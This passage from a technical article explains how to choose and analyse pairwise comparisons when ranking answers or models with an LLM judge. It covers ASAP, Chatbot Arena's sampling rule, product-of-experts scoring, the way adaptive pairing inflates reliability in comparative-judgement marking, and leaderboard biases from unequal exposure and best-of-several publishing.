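The possible gain from choosing pairs depends on how widely the items' scores are spread. If 100 answers are spaced 0.1 apart in score, a random pair gives 0.084 units of information on average, while an evenly matched pair gives 0.25. Perfect selection could then reduce the number of comparisons by about two thirds. If the spacing is only 0.02, the best answer beats the worst 88% of the time, so nearly every pair is informative and perfect selection could reduce comparisons by at most about 13%. Real methods achieve smaller reductions because the scores are unknown at the start and because comparing only neighbours lets errors build up along the list.

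All four criteria also treat a repeated comparison as new evidence, which is mostly wrong when an LLM judge sees the same two answers again. The program should therefore remove a pair from the candidates after its one or two judge calls.

### ASAP and Hybrid-MST

The best-tested method based on information gain is ASAP, from *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020). It comes from research on image and video quality, where the judges are people. It uses a normal curve where Bradley-Terry uses a logistic one, and it estimates a mean and a variance for each score.

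For each candidate pair, ASAP refits the model twice, once for each possible winner, and updates every item's score both times. Most earlier methods saved time by updating only the two items in the pair. When Mikhailiuk and colleagues tested ASAP with that shortcut, it was clearly less accurate. ASAP instead saves time by usually skipping pairs with an obvious winner. The chance that it evaluates a pair rises with the probability of an upset, and every item keeps at least one candidate opponent. This removes up to 80% of the calculations without a loss of accuracy.

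ASAP selects pairs in batches. It goes through the pairs from most to least informative and adds each one unless it would close a loop with pairs already in the batch. The result is a spanning tree, a set of N−1 pairs that links all N items. In the three-answer example, the batch would be A–C and either A–B or B–C. For 100 answers, it would be 99 pairs, which the judge can process in parallel. Batches were more accurate than choosing one pair at a time, because one-at-a-time selection compared some items far more often than others.

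The spanning tree comes from *Hybrid-MST* (2018), which combines it with selecting the single most informative pair. The method is meant to work with both few and many comparisons, and to produce batches that many crowd workers can label at once. It calculates a pair's gain using only the two items in that pair, so it makes each choice faster than ASAP does.

In a simulation with 200 items, ASAP needed 7,065 comparisons to bring the typical error of the scores down to 0.15, a third fewer than the 10,550 *Hybrid-MST* needed. With 20 items, ASAP needed about two-thirds fewer. At five seconds per comparison, it took 40 minutes (about 480 comparisons), while *Hybrid-MST* took two hours (about 1,440).

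Accurate scores can also require many comparisons. In the 200-item test, each item was in about 71 comparisons, while most of the judges in Xiong and colleagues' study came close to their highest correlation with 10 to 15 random comparisons per question. ASAP's advantage also depends on the measure. In simulations with 20 items, the methods based on information gain estimated scores more accurately than quicksort or a Swiss schedule but had no clear advantage in ordering the items, so a sort is about as good and much simpler when only the order is needed.

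Two things limit what the result means for an LLM judge. Twenty items form only 190 pairs, so 480 comparisons must include many repeats, and the simulation treats every repeat as new evidence. The test also did not include randomly chosen pairs, so it shows that ASAP beats the other selection methods tested, but not how many comparisons it saves over a sparse random design with a good fit.

Teachers who mark essays by comparing them also have to choose which pairs to compare. Gray, Rahat and colleagues (2024) address this in *A Bayesian active learning approach to comparative judgement within education assessment*. They keep a separate distribution for each pair's win rate and next ask about the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. In their simulations, this always matched or beat random pairing. But they report that people who use comparative judgement in schools have partly gone back to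 random pairs, because earlier adaptive methods inflated the reliability figures. The next section explains how that happens.

### Chatbot Arena's rule

The best-known selection rule for ranking AI models is the one that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, proposed for the voting site of that name. It draws each pair of models with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the interval around that pair's win rate:

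$$P(\text{pair}) \;\propto\; \sqrt{\frac{V}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{V}{n+1}}$$

Here n is the number of votes on the pair so far, and V is the estimated variance of a vote. If we take V as the variance of a single win-or-lose vote, it is 0.25 for an even pair. The value is then 0.0074 after 10 votes and 0.00025 after 100, about 30 times less.

The rule depends much less on how close two models are. With the same number of votes, a 90/10 pair gets 60% of the weight of an even pair. The weight falls steeply as votes accumulate, which narrows the gap, so in the long run a 90/10 pair gets about 82% as many votes as an even one. The rule therefore mostly evens out the number of votes per pair, which makes sense for a site that publishes a table of win rates.

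This rule is wrong for 100 answers to one question. A pair with no votes has infinite weight, so the program would have to compare all 4,950 pairs once before the formula had any effect.

Chiang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation, with votes drawn from scores they had fitted to 213,576 real ones.

| Goal | Random pairs | Chatbot Arena's rule | Extra votes with random pairs | Votes the rule saves |
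|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates of pairs, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 54% | 35% |
| Bradley-Terry scores, to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% | 5% |

The original paper reports that random sampling needs 54% more votes, so the saving is 35%. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) miscites this as "a 54% reduction in required battles". The 35% saving applies only to the win rates of individual pairs. For the scores that leaderboards use to rank models, the saving was 5%.

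Uneven vote counts may explain the difference between 35% and 5%. About 50 models form 1,225 pairs, so 6,800 votes amount to five or six per pair, and random draws leave some pairs with only one or two. Evening out the counts improves the estimates for those pairs a lot, but it helps a Bradley-Terry fit less, because the fit also uses both models' results against others.

The site, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena, has since moved towards uniform sampling. In September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* gave models with high scores or wide intervals a higher chance of selection. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* described the chances as "typically uniform", with adjustments such as extra votes for new or leading models. The current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the uniform default and mentions adjustments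 for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", but drops the examples. Arena reweights the votes when it fits the scores, which a later section covers.

Arena shows strong models more often partly because its visitors prefer good answers. This reason doesn't apply to an LLM judge, so a developer has no reason to copy that part of the policy. Still, Arena, the site for which the adaptive rule was designed, now samples its public models almost evenly.

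### Soft verdicts as measurements of a gap

The methods so far use only who won. When the judge also returns probabilities, each comparison carries more information, and Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, built a method around this. It treats each soft verdict as a rough measurement of the gap between two scores. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.8 against B, the method takes A's score to be about 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 higher than B's, give or take a normally distributed error:

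$$s_i - s_j \sim \mathcal{N}\left(p_{ij} - 0.5,\; \sigma^2\right)$$

The size of the error, σ, is the same for every pair, and the unit of the scores is arbitrary. Each of these statements is called an expert. Multiplying all their probability densities gives one joint distribution for the scores, which is why the method is called a product of experts. When we multiply normal densities, the squared errors in their exponents add up. The most probable scores are therefore the ones that minimise

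$$\sum_{(i,j)} \left[\, s_i - s_j - (p_{ij} - 0.5) \,\right]^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution can be written down directly:

$$\hat s = (W^{\mathsf T} W)^{-1} W^{\mathsf T} \mu$$

Each row of W represents one comparison, with +1 for the first item and −1 for the second. The list μ holds the values p − 0.5. An extra row in W and an extra zero in μ set the first score to zero.

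Suppose the judge gives A 0.8 against B, B 0.7 against C, and A 0.9 against C. The measured gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. These are slightly inconsistent, because the first two add up to a gap of 0.5 between A and C, not 0.4. Least squares spreads the discrepancy of 0.1 equally over the three measurements and puts A 0.27 above B, B 0.17 above C, and A 0.43 above C (rounded).

A second version fits a Bradley-Terry model to the soft verdicts, which has no direct solution. The two versions scored almost the same in most tests, but the version with normal errors sometimes did poorly when there were very few comparisons.

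The method can also correct for position bias without a second call per pair. If the program randomizes the display order, an unbiased judge should give the first item an average win probability of 0.5. Llama2-7B gave it 0.78, so the program subtracts 0.78 instead of 0.5 from each probability. With this correction, judging each pair in one order did about as well as judging it in both orders with the same total number of calls, and often slightly better when there were few calls.

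### Choosing the pairs for a product of experts

Because every measurement has the same error, the uncertainty of the scores depends only on which pairs the judge compares. The verdicts don't enter into it. The factor p(1−p) becomes a constant, so D-optimality and the largest-variance criterion always choose the same pair:

$$\arg\max_{i,j}\; A_{ii} + A_{jj} - 2A_{ij}, \qquad A = (W^{\mathsf T}W)^{-1}$$

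If two items are linked only through a third, the estimated difference between their scores has twice the variance it would have after one direct comparison, so the rule keeps selecting pairs that are far apart in the network of comparisons.

The program can choose every pair before the first judge call, which makes this a fixed design. All the calls can then run in parallel, and a lucky early verdict can't influence which pairs come later.

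If we use the Bradley-Terry version instead, the factor p(1−p) comes back and the rule becomes adaptive:

$$\arg\max_{i,j}\; p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\left( A_{ii} + A_{jj} - 2A_{ij} \right)$$

Liusie and colleagues found that this gave better results than the fixed rule when comparisons were few, but the program has to refit the scores after each verdict. Refitting is more worthwhile when it takes little computation compared with a judge call.

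### What lies behind the 2% figure

Liusie and colleagues report that using 2% of the comparisons can give results similar to using all of them.

The smaller set has 100 news articles with 16 summaries each. Each article has 240 possible comparisons, counting both orders, and the test used 48 of them. The table shows the correlation with human ratings, on a scale of 100, averaged over five small open judges.

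| How the verdicts become scores | 48 random comparisons | 48 selected comparisons | All 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wins | 29.5 | 31.2 | 37.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, wins and losses only | 31.7 | – | 37.8 |
| Average probability | 32.4 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Product of experts, normal errors | 35.5 | 36.2 | 38.0 |
| Product of experts, Bradley-Terry curve | 35.8 | 36.4 | 38.0 |

With random pairs, scoring items by the product of experts instead of their share of wins raises the correlation by 6.3 points. About a third of that gain comes from fitting a model at all, and the rest from using the probabilities. Selecting the pairs then adds only 0.6 points. Selection helps most (1.7 points) when the program only counts wins, probably because a count does not otherwise correct for an uneven draw of opponents. The difference between selected and random pairs becomes negligible as the number of comparisons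 grows.

The 2% figure comes from larger sets, one of 1,056 short stories and one of 658 reading-comprehension questions. Liusie and colleagues drew all the pairs for these sets at random, so selection contributed nothing. The product of experts had mostly stopped improving by ten comparisons per text, which for the stories is 10,560 comparisons, or about 2% of the 557,040 pairs. Increasing this to 50 per text raised the correlation with human ratings by only 0.3 points on average, across three judges and four qualities.

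The experiment's "all comparisons" reference was actually a sample of 200,000 comparisons, because judging every pair would have been too expensive. The researchers drew the smaller sets from that sample. The curves flatten well before 200,000, so judging every pair would probably not have changed the result.

Someone who doesn't want an adaptive design can therefore get most of the benefit from a random design with a fitted model, at least for the correlation with human ratings. The extra gain from probabilities may be smaller with a judge that reasons before its verdict, which FlanT5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B did not do here.

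### Starting without any scores

At the start, the loop has no comparisons from which to estimate scores. ASAP gives every item the same score, so all pairs look equally informative and the first batch is an arbitrary tree. Liusie and colleagues made sure that every text appeared in at least one comparison and began their tests with twice as many comparisons as texts.

The first few verdicts can distort an adaptive rule's choices more than they distort a ranking. To keep the scores finite, Liusie and colleagues use a weak prior that adds 1/(N−1) of a win to each comparison. With 100 items and that prior applied to both sides, one win and no losses implies a gap of ln 100 = 4.6, which gives the winner a 99% chance in a rematch. That does little harm when the pairs are random. But a rule that picks pairs with close scores would treat the two items as far apart after a single verdict, and stop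 comparing either one with items scored near the other.

A stronger prior prevents this. Adding half a win to each side turns the same record into 1.5 to 0.5, which implies a gap of 1.1 and a 75% chance. Mikhailiuk and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem even with a prior that keeps the scores close together. When the items were nearly equal, the first estimates exaggerated the distances between them, and later comparisons reduced those distances.

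It makes sense to start with random or pre-selected pairs and switch to the adaptive rule only after every item has been compared with several others. An existing rough ranking can shorten this phase if the prior built from it is weak enough for the judge's verdicts to override.

### Narrowing the interval of a single model

A leaderboard sometimes needs to know more about one model only, such as a new entry or one close to a cut-off. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, choose comparisons for that purpose with influence functions, a way of estimating how a fit would change if one data point were added, without refitting. They measure the target model's uncertainty as

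$$f_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j n_{ij}\, p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}$$

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times models i and j have met. Adding a comparison lowers this value in proportion to its p(1−p), so a direct effect favours opponents of similar strength. There is also an indirect effect, because the new verdict shifts the fitted scores and so changes how informative all the earlier comparisons were. The influence score combines the two, and the program adds the comparison with the largest predicted drop.

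The measure treats the opponents' scores as known, so it overstates how informative it would be to compare a new model with a close rival that is nearly untested. The variance of the score difference, or D-optimality restricted to pairs with the target model, accounts for the rival's uncertainty.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose three target models per dataset, one each from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, and added 12 comparisons for each. Their method narrowed the target's interval by 0.37% on average. A rule in the style of Chatbot Arena, which picks uncertain comparisons that involve the target, narrowed it by 0.32%, and random pairs narrowed it by 0.02%. The first two results are practically equal given the variation between datasets, so nearly all the benefit comes from choosing comparisons that involve the target.

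The changes are tiny because the datasets were already large. The main dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models, or about 1,800 per model, so 12 more votes for a model would narrow its interval by only about a third of a percent. For a new model with 20 comparisons, 12 more would narrow the interval by roughly 20%. The experiment also didn't use a judge. The program counted every added comparison as a win for the higher-ranked model, so the results can't show how well the method works with real verdicts, which include upsets.

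The same influence scores can show how much a ranking depends on a few results. In the main dataset, reversing three well-chosen votes out of 57,477 put a different model first. A developer with a few calls left could use the scores to find such verdicts and have the judge compare those pairs again with the order swapped.

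## How adaptive selection distorts ratings and reliability figures

With an adaptive design, one early fluke can affect much of the later data. As a result, the fitted scores can end up too far apart, which also makes them look more reliable than they are. If the judge's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of pairs can also change which item ranks first. Some items also get far more comparisons than others, which distorts the ratings when the number of comparisons depends on the results or when someone publishes only the best of several entries.

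### Why a lucky start lasts

Suppose 160 answers are equally good and the judge flips a coin for every verdict. The program starts with four random comparisons per answer. On average, 10 answers win all four, 40 win three, 60 win two, 40 win one and 10 win none. If we score each answer as if its opponents were average, and add half a win and half a loss to its record, four wins give a score of 2.2, three wins give 0.85 and two wins give 0.

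Eight more comparisons with random opponents would correct most of this distortion. An answer that won its first four comparisons would win about half of the next eight, and its score would fall from 2.2 to 0.64.

An adaptive program might instead pair each answer with others that have the same record, because their scores are close. The 10 lucky answers then have 40 comparisons among themselves. Every win for one of them is a loss for another, so these comparisons can't lower the group's scores as a whole. The gap between the lucky group and the rest still depends entirely on the first four rounds. A real program refits the scores as it goes, and some of the lucky answers drop back, so the error shrinks, but more slowly than with random pairs.

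The fitting method treats both designs alike. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, split the probability of the whole data set into two factors:

$$P(\text{data}) = \prod_{i,j} p_{ij}^{\,c_{ij}} \;\times\; \prod_{r} P(\text{pairs in round } r \mid \text{earlier verdicts})$$

Here cᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j. The second factor doesn't contain the scores, so the same verdicts give the same fitted scores under either design. But an adaptive design produces extreme sets of verdicts more often.

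Hamilton and Tawn compare this to a problem with stopping rules. If someone flips a fair coin ten times and reports the share of heads, the result will be right on average. If they instead stop at the first head, the share will be 100%, 50%, 33% or lower, depending on how many flips it took, and will average 69% over many repetitions. The share is calculated the same way in both cases, but the stopping rule biases the second result.

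### The reliability formula

Education researchers usually summarise the quality of such ratings with a figure called scale separation reliability (SSR). Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, give the formula as

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{\sigma^2 - \text{MSE}}{\sigma^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of the estimated scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. The result is supposed to be the share of the variation between scores that reflects real differences.

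With the coin-flipping judge, the correct SSR is zero. After 12 random comparisons per answer, σ² and MSE are both about 0.3, so SSR is close to zero. With same-record pairing, differences between the groups alone give a variance of 0.96, because the luck of the first four rounds remains, while the eight extra comparisons reduce MSE to about 0.35. SSR is then 1 − 0.35/0.96 = 0.63, and differences within the groups push it higher. The formula counts the early luck as real variation and treats the later comparisons as if they had tested it.

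### The dispute over school marking

Schools and exam boards that mark essays by comparative judgement had this problem long before anyone used LLM judges. Teachers or examiners compare pairs of essays, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns their verdicts into scores. Alastair Pollitt, formerly of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, proposed an adaptive version that pairs essays with similar estimated scores.

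Studies of adaptive comparative judgement reported very high reliabilities. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97. Barber, in *Five Go Marking an Exam Question*, says the method's reliability is typically claimed to be above 0.93, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for conventional marking. The method also seemed to need few comparisons. Verhavert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which comparative judgement needed at least 14 comparisons per piece of work to reach a reliability of 0.70 and 37 to reach 0.90, while the adaptive version was said to reach 0.94 after about 13.

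A simple calculation shows what such a claim implies. One comparison gives at most 0.25 units of information, so after m comparisons per item the average squared standard error can't be below 4/m. Therefore

$$\text{SSR} \le 1 - \frac{4}{m\,\sigma^2}$$

With 13 comparisons, a reliability of 0.94 requires the scores to have a standard deviation of at least 2.26. At that minimum, an essay one standard deviation above the average would beat an average essay 91% of the time. That is possible, but the reliability figure holds only if the essays really are that far apart.

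Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment tested the method in 2015 with simulated verdicts. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate scale separation reliability (SSR), and that even random verdicts can produce values above 0.8. Chris Wheadon worked for No More Marking, which runs a large comparative judgement platform, so some of the criticism came from inside the field.

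Pollitt objected that the simulations didn't represent real assessments. Bramley's side answered that Pollitt had taken the spread of scores in his own simulations from earlier adaptive studies, and so had assumed what was in dispute.

*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) compared an adaptive and a non-adaptive study of English essays. As Hamilton and Tawn describe the data, 18 examiners judged 150 essays in adaptive pairs, with 14.4 comparisons per essay, and 16 others judged the same essays in random pairs, with 13.3 per essay. The first group also compared nearly every possible pair among 20 of the essays, which gave a scale that adaptive pairing couldn't have stretched.

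The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97. The all-play-all check reduced this to 0.82, and the random study gave 0.70 (0.84 and 0.72 in the later journal version). The scores from random pairs agreed slightly better than the adaptive scores with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for different essays by the same students. The adaptive design produced a much higher reliability figure than the random design with about the same number of comparisons, but no visible gain in validity.

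The spread of the scores explains most of the difference. The standard deviation was 4.65 in the adaptive study, 1.77 in the random study and 1.52 when Hamilton and Tawn fitted all the data together. An essay one standard deviation above the average would beat an average one 99% of the time if the standard deviation were 4.65, but 82% of the time if it were 1.52. By the formula above, 14.4 comparisons per essay and a standard deviation of 1.52 allow a reliability of 0.88 at most, so 0.97 couldn't have been right.

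### How the software makers responded

According to Hamilton and Tawn, Digital Assess, whose platform used Pollitt's method, made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking stopped work on its own adaptive scheme. Hamilton and Tawn regret this because adaptive pairing provides more information per judgement, and the problem with the reliability figures is keeping assessors from using it.

RM Compare, another adaptive platform, accepts the criticism but says it has dealt with it. Its undated post *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* says that developers refined the algorithm, and cites a 2025 study of spoken language tests in which SSR values of at least 0.90 came with strong split-half reliability and close agreement with conventional scores. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the agreement with conventional scores is useful evidence because those scores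 don't depend on which pairs were compared.

Split-half reliability is less convincing under adaptive selection. Researchers divide the verdicts into two halves, fit each half separately and correlate the scores. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, describe this and SSR as the two estimates in widespread use. But if both halves come from one adaptive session, they share a schedule. An essay that gets lucky verdicts in one half will be paired with highly rated essays in both, and winning half of those comparisons raises its score in both. The halves can therefore agree partly because of the same luck. Two sessions that choose their pairs independently would avoid this.

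Another RM Compare post, *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, recommends aiming for an SSR of 0.8 instead of 0.7 when the stakes are high, partly as a buffer against remaining inflation. A higher threshold is a weak safeguard on its own, since random verdicts produced SSRs above 0.8 in the 2015 simulations, though those simulations may have used a more aggressive algorithm than the current one.

### Anchoring new items to a reference set

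Computerised exams also adapt to earlier answers, by giving students questions that match their estimated ability, but they don't have this problem. Verhavert and colleagues explain that exam developers measure each question's difficulty in advance, often on hundreds of students. A lucky student may get harder questions, but that luck doesn't change the questions' measured difficulty. In Pollitt's method, by contrast, both essays in a pair have uncertain scores.

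They therefore propose comparing new essays only with a reference set whose scores are already fixed:

1. Compare the reference essays with one another in mostly random pairs until their scores are reliable, then freeze the scores.
2. Pair each new essay with a random reference essay from the middle of the scale.
3. Estimate the new essay's score, and pair it next with the reference essay closest to that estimate.
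4. Repeat until the new essay's score is precise enough or it reaches a maximum number of comparisons.

In a test with 160 economics essays, assessors first made 2,400 comparisons, with each essay appearing in 30. The researchers then removed 20 essays and scored them again by comparing each with ten of the other 140. The standard deviation of the 20 scores was originally 2.15. It changed by only 0.04 to 0.12 with the most reliable reference set, but rose by 0.86 to 1.11 with a poorly measured one, so fixing the scores too early makes the exaggerated spread part of the scale.

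The first stage of this test also shows that adaptive pairing isn't the only cause of exaggerated scores. With mostly random pairs, the standard deviation of the reference scores was 2.75 after eight comparisons per essay and 2.13 after 30. But SSR after eight comparisons was only 0.50, which correctly indicated that the scores were unreliable.

The test had no replications, and the same assessors took part in both stages, so some may have remembered the essays. The method also needs many comparisons before it saves any, so it suits a leaderboard that keeps adding models, or an exam that runs every year, better than a single ranking of 100 answers.

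### A penalty that works on adaptive data

The other remedy is to change the penalty on large scores in the Bradley-Terry fit. Hamilton and Tawn found that the form of this penalty matters a great deal when pairs are chosen adaptively.

The usual penalty in comparative judgement adjusts an item's number of wins according to its win record:

$$a_r = \varepsilon\left(1 - 2\,\frac{w_r}{m_r}\right)$$

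Here w is the number of wins, m is the number of comparisons, and ε is 0.3 by default in the software that No More Marking uses. This penalty fails on adaptive data because good matching gives nearly every item a win rate of about 50%. An item with 10 wins in 20 gets no adjustment, even if all its opponents are near the top and its fitted score is far too high.

The alternative, which they call the α-adjustment, uses the item's average predicted chance of beating all the other items, including those it never met:

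$$a_r = \alpha\left(1 - 2\,\bar p_r\right)$$

If the fitted scores imply that the same item would beat the others 95% of the time on average, the fit subtracts 0.27 of a win when α = 0.3. This has the same effect as giving each of the n items α/(n−1) extra wins over every other item.

In simulations of 100 items with 20 comparisons each, all the penalties tested worked well with random pairs. With Swiss pairing, only the α-adjustment gave about the right spread. The next table shows the standard deviation of the scores for the 150 English essays.

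| Fit | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Firth's bias correction, a general statistical method | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Penalty on the win record, ε = 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| A quarter of a win and of a loss against an imaginary average item | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

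The fits to all the data mostly agree, while the fits to the adaptive data range from 1.43 to 4.60. On adaptive data, the penalty can therefore affect the spread more than the verdicts do. Bringing the adaptive result into line with the rest required α = 0.5, which shrank the fit to the random data too much. Someone with only adaptive data wouldn't know which α to choose.

Hamilton and Tawn also propose a bootstrap correction, which they report removes most of the bias in simulations whatever the initial penalty. They couldn't apply it to the English essays because it requires the exact scheduling rule, and the details weren't available.

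Neither remedy is necessary for someone who only wants a ranking. Verhavert and colleagues note that adaptive pairing may be fairly harmless in that case, although an inflated reliability figure could still make that person trust the ranking too much.

### When the choice of pairs changes the order

Exaggerated scores become more accurate as comparisons accumulate, but more data doesn't always remove the effect of how pairs were chosen. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, different ways of sampling pairs can lead to different rankings, however many comparisons are collected.

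Three models can have true win rates that no set of three scores fits, even when there is no cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the scores imply that A should beat C 93% of the time, but the true rate might be only 60%. The fitted scores are then a compromise, and they fit best on the pairs with the most comparisons.

If every pair has the same number of comparisons, B is rated 0.146 above A on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the A–B pair has eight times as many comparisons as each of the other pairs, A is rated 0.31 above B. An adaptive rule could easily produce that imbalance, because A and B have similar ratings.

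We can find the point where the order flips by assuming that A and B are level. Each of them must then have a predicted win rate of 75% against C, because C wins 40% of the time against A and 10% against B, and the average of these is 25%. A wins 15 percentage points less often against C than the fit predicts. Against B, the prediction is 50%, and A wins 10 points more often than that. If the A–B pair has w times as many comparisons as each other pair, A's surplus and shortfall balance when

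$$10w = 15, \quad \text{so} \quad w = 1.5$$

Above 1.5, A comes first, and below it, B does. Suppose two teams use the same judge and the same models, and each collects 10,000 verdicts:

| Comparisons of A–B, B–C and A–C | Leader | Lead | 95% interval from the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,333 each | B | 0.146 | 0.09 to 0.20 |
| 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 | A | 0.31 | 0.27 to 0.36 |

The two teams would report different clear winners. If each team collected a million verdicts, the intervals would be a tenth as wide, but the leads would be the same.

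Both orders can be defended. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both of the others, while B is the Borda winner, with an average win rate of 65% against A's 60%. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by total wins, so it puts B first. As A–B comparisons make up more of the data, the fit moves closer to the direct result between those two, which favors A. In an adaptive design, the selection rule determines which criterion the ranking reflects, without anyone having chosen it, and this can change as the rule shifts comparisons from one pair to another.

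Sargent and colleagues deal with this by defining the target in advance as the best-fitting scores when every pair has equal weight, then using inverse-probability weighting to correct for each pair's chance of being selected. The next section explains that correction and what it requires of the design.

### When some items get more comparisons

Adaptive designs usually compare some items far more often than others. By itself, this affects only the precision of the ratings. An item with ten times as many comparisons of the same kind has an uncertainty interval about a third as wide. A leaderboard that shows ranks without intervals hides this difference in precision, which can be large. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

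Unequal exposure becomes a source of bias when it depends on the results. Suppose an item has a true win rate of 50%. A program compares it once, drops it if it loses, and compares it once more if it wins. Half the time, its recorded win rate is 0%. A quarter of the time it is 100%, and a quarter of the time it is 50%. The average is 37.5%. A statistics seminar at the University of British Columbia, UBC (2018), gave the general formula for drug trials that adjust doses as they go:

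$$E\left[\frac{T}{N}\right] = p - \frac{\text{Cov}(T/N,\; N)}{E[N]}$$

An item in a ranking has T wins in N comparisons and a true win rate of p. If items that do well get more comparisons, the covariance between T/N and N is positive, and the recorded win rate T/N is below p on average. Knockout tournaments and many dueling bandit algorithms work this way. They may still find the right winner, but their recorded win rates make the eliminated items look worse than they are.

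### Publishing the best of several entries

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores creates the opposite bias, because if the entries are equally good, the one with the highest score was probably lucky. On average, the highest score is 0.56 standard errors too high with two such entries, 1.5 with ten, and 2.0 with 27. After 1,000 evenly matched comparisons, the standard error is about 11 Elo points. Someone who tests 27 equally good variants with that many comparisons each and publishes only the best score would therefore gain about 22 points from luck alone.

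*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated Chatbot Arena using combined data on two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few companies could test several private variants at once and didn't have to publish every score. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

If the variants differ in quality, some of the winner's advantage is real, and there is nothing wrong with releasing the best model. The part of the score due to luck would fade if the site rated the released model only on new votes. Singh and colleagues also raise the concern that nothing guaranteed customers could use the leaderboard version.

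The Leaderboard Illusion also reports large differences in exposure. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of votes, ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. More votes narrow the interval around a model's rating and give its provider more examples of what visitors ask and prefer. In a controlled experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The improvement is real on this kind of prompt but may not carry over to other uses.

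The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the models removed without notice, 64% were open-weight or open-source. A removed model is never compared with newer ones, so its ranking relative to them depends on a chain of older results. Singh and colleagues argue that this breaks assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model and makes the rankings less reliable.

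Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had entered its own models. They began the investigation after noticing that one of those models received few votes. They disclose this, and also that Cohere launched private variants to measure the effect of multiple entries. In November 2024 they raised the unequal sampling with the site's organisers, who published a policy the following month committing them to a consistent sampling rate. The researchers say sampling rates continued to differ. Uniform sampling has since become the site's default.

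The researchers recommend, among other changes, banning the withdrawal of scores, setting a public limit on private variants, and returning to the sampling rule that Chiang and colleagues originally proposed for the site. Because that rule depends mostly on vote counts, it should reduce the differences in how often models are shown without spreading the scores much further apart.

### The same problems with an LLM judge

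The evidence on exaggerated scores comes from human judges and simulations, so applying it to LLM judges is an inference. These studies don't test how large the effect is with a real LLM judge. But the mechanism doesn't require an inconsistent judge. In the example with 160 answers, the program never has to compare the same pair twice, so the lucky group would form and stay together even if the judge would repeat every verdict when asked again.

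Fixed errors can also inflate reliability, even when pairs are chosen at random. If the program asks about every pair twice and counts the identical verdicts as independent, MSE halves while the scores barely change. This raises a reliability of 0.70 to 0.85 without any new evidence.

Reliability also means less with a single LLM judge. In the school studies, SSR partly reflected agreement among 16 or 18 examiners. With one LLM, it reflects only how well a single score per item summarises that model's verdicts, so a judge that always prefers the longer answer would produce a very high SSR.

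The dependence on which pairs the program compares should also persist, because it comes from the win rates themselves. How much it matters in practice depends on how badly the Bradley-Terry model fits. In the earlier example from Xu and colleagues' ranking of 20 models, the win rates differed by only about four points from what Bradley-Terry implies. If that is typical, the choice of pairs would mainly affect the order of models that are already close. For single answers, the order of selection stops mattering once the judge has compared every pair equally often, because all the weights are then equal.

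Picking the highest-scoring of several entries also inflates its score when the judge is an LLM. A developer who tests 20 equally good prompts and reports the winner's score from the same comparisons can expect it to be almost 1.9 standard errors too high. With a nearly deterministic judge, repeating those comparisons will reproduce the lucky result, so checking the score requires new inputs or new opponents. New inputs won't reveal that a prompt won because its outputs suit the judge's fixed preferences, but a different judge or a sample of human verdicts might.

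## Collecting and analysing adaptive comparisons so that the ratings hold

In the three-model example, two teams with the same judge named different leaders because one of them compared A and B eight times as often as each other pair. A developer can prevent this by drawing pairs at random with known probabilities and correcting for those probabilities in the fit. The procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what the ranking should estimate.
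2. Mix the adaptive rule with uniform random sampling, so that every pair always has some chance of selection.
3. Log the selected pair's probability with each verdict.
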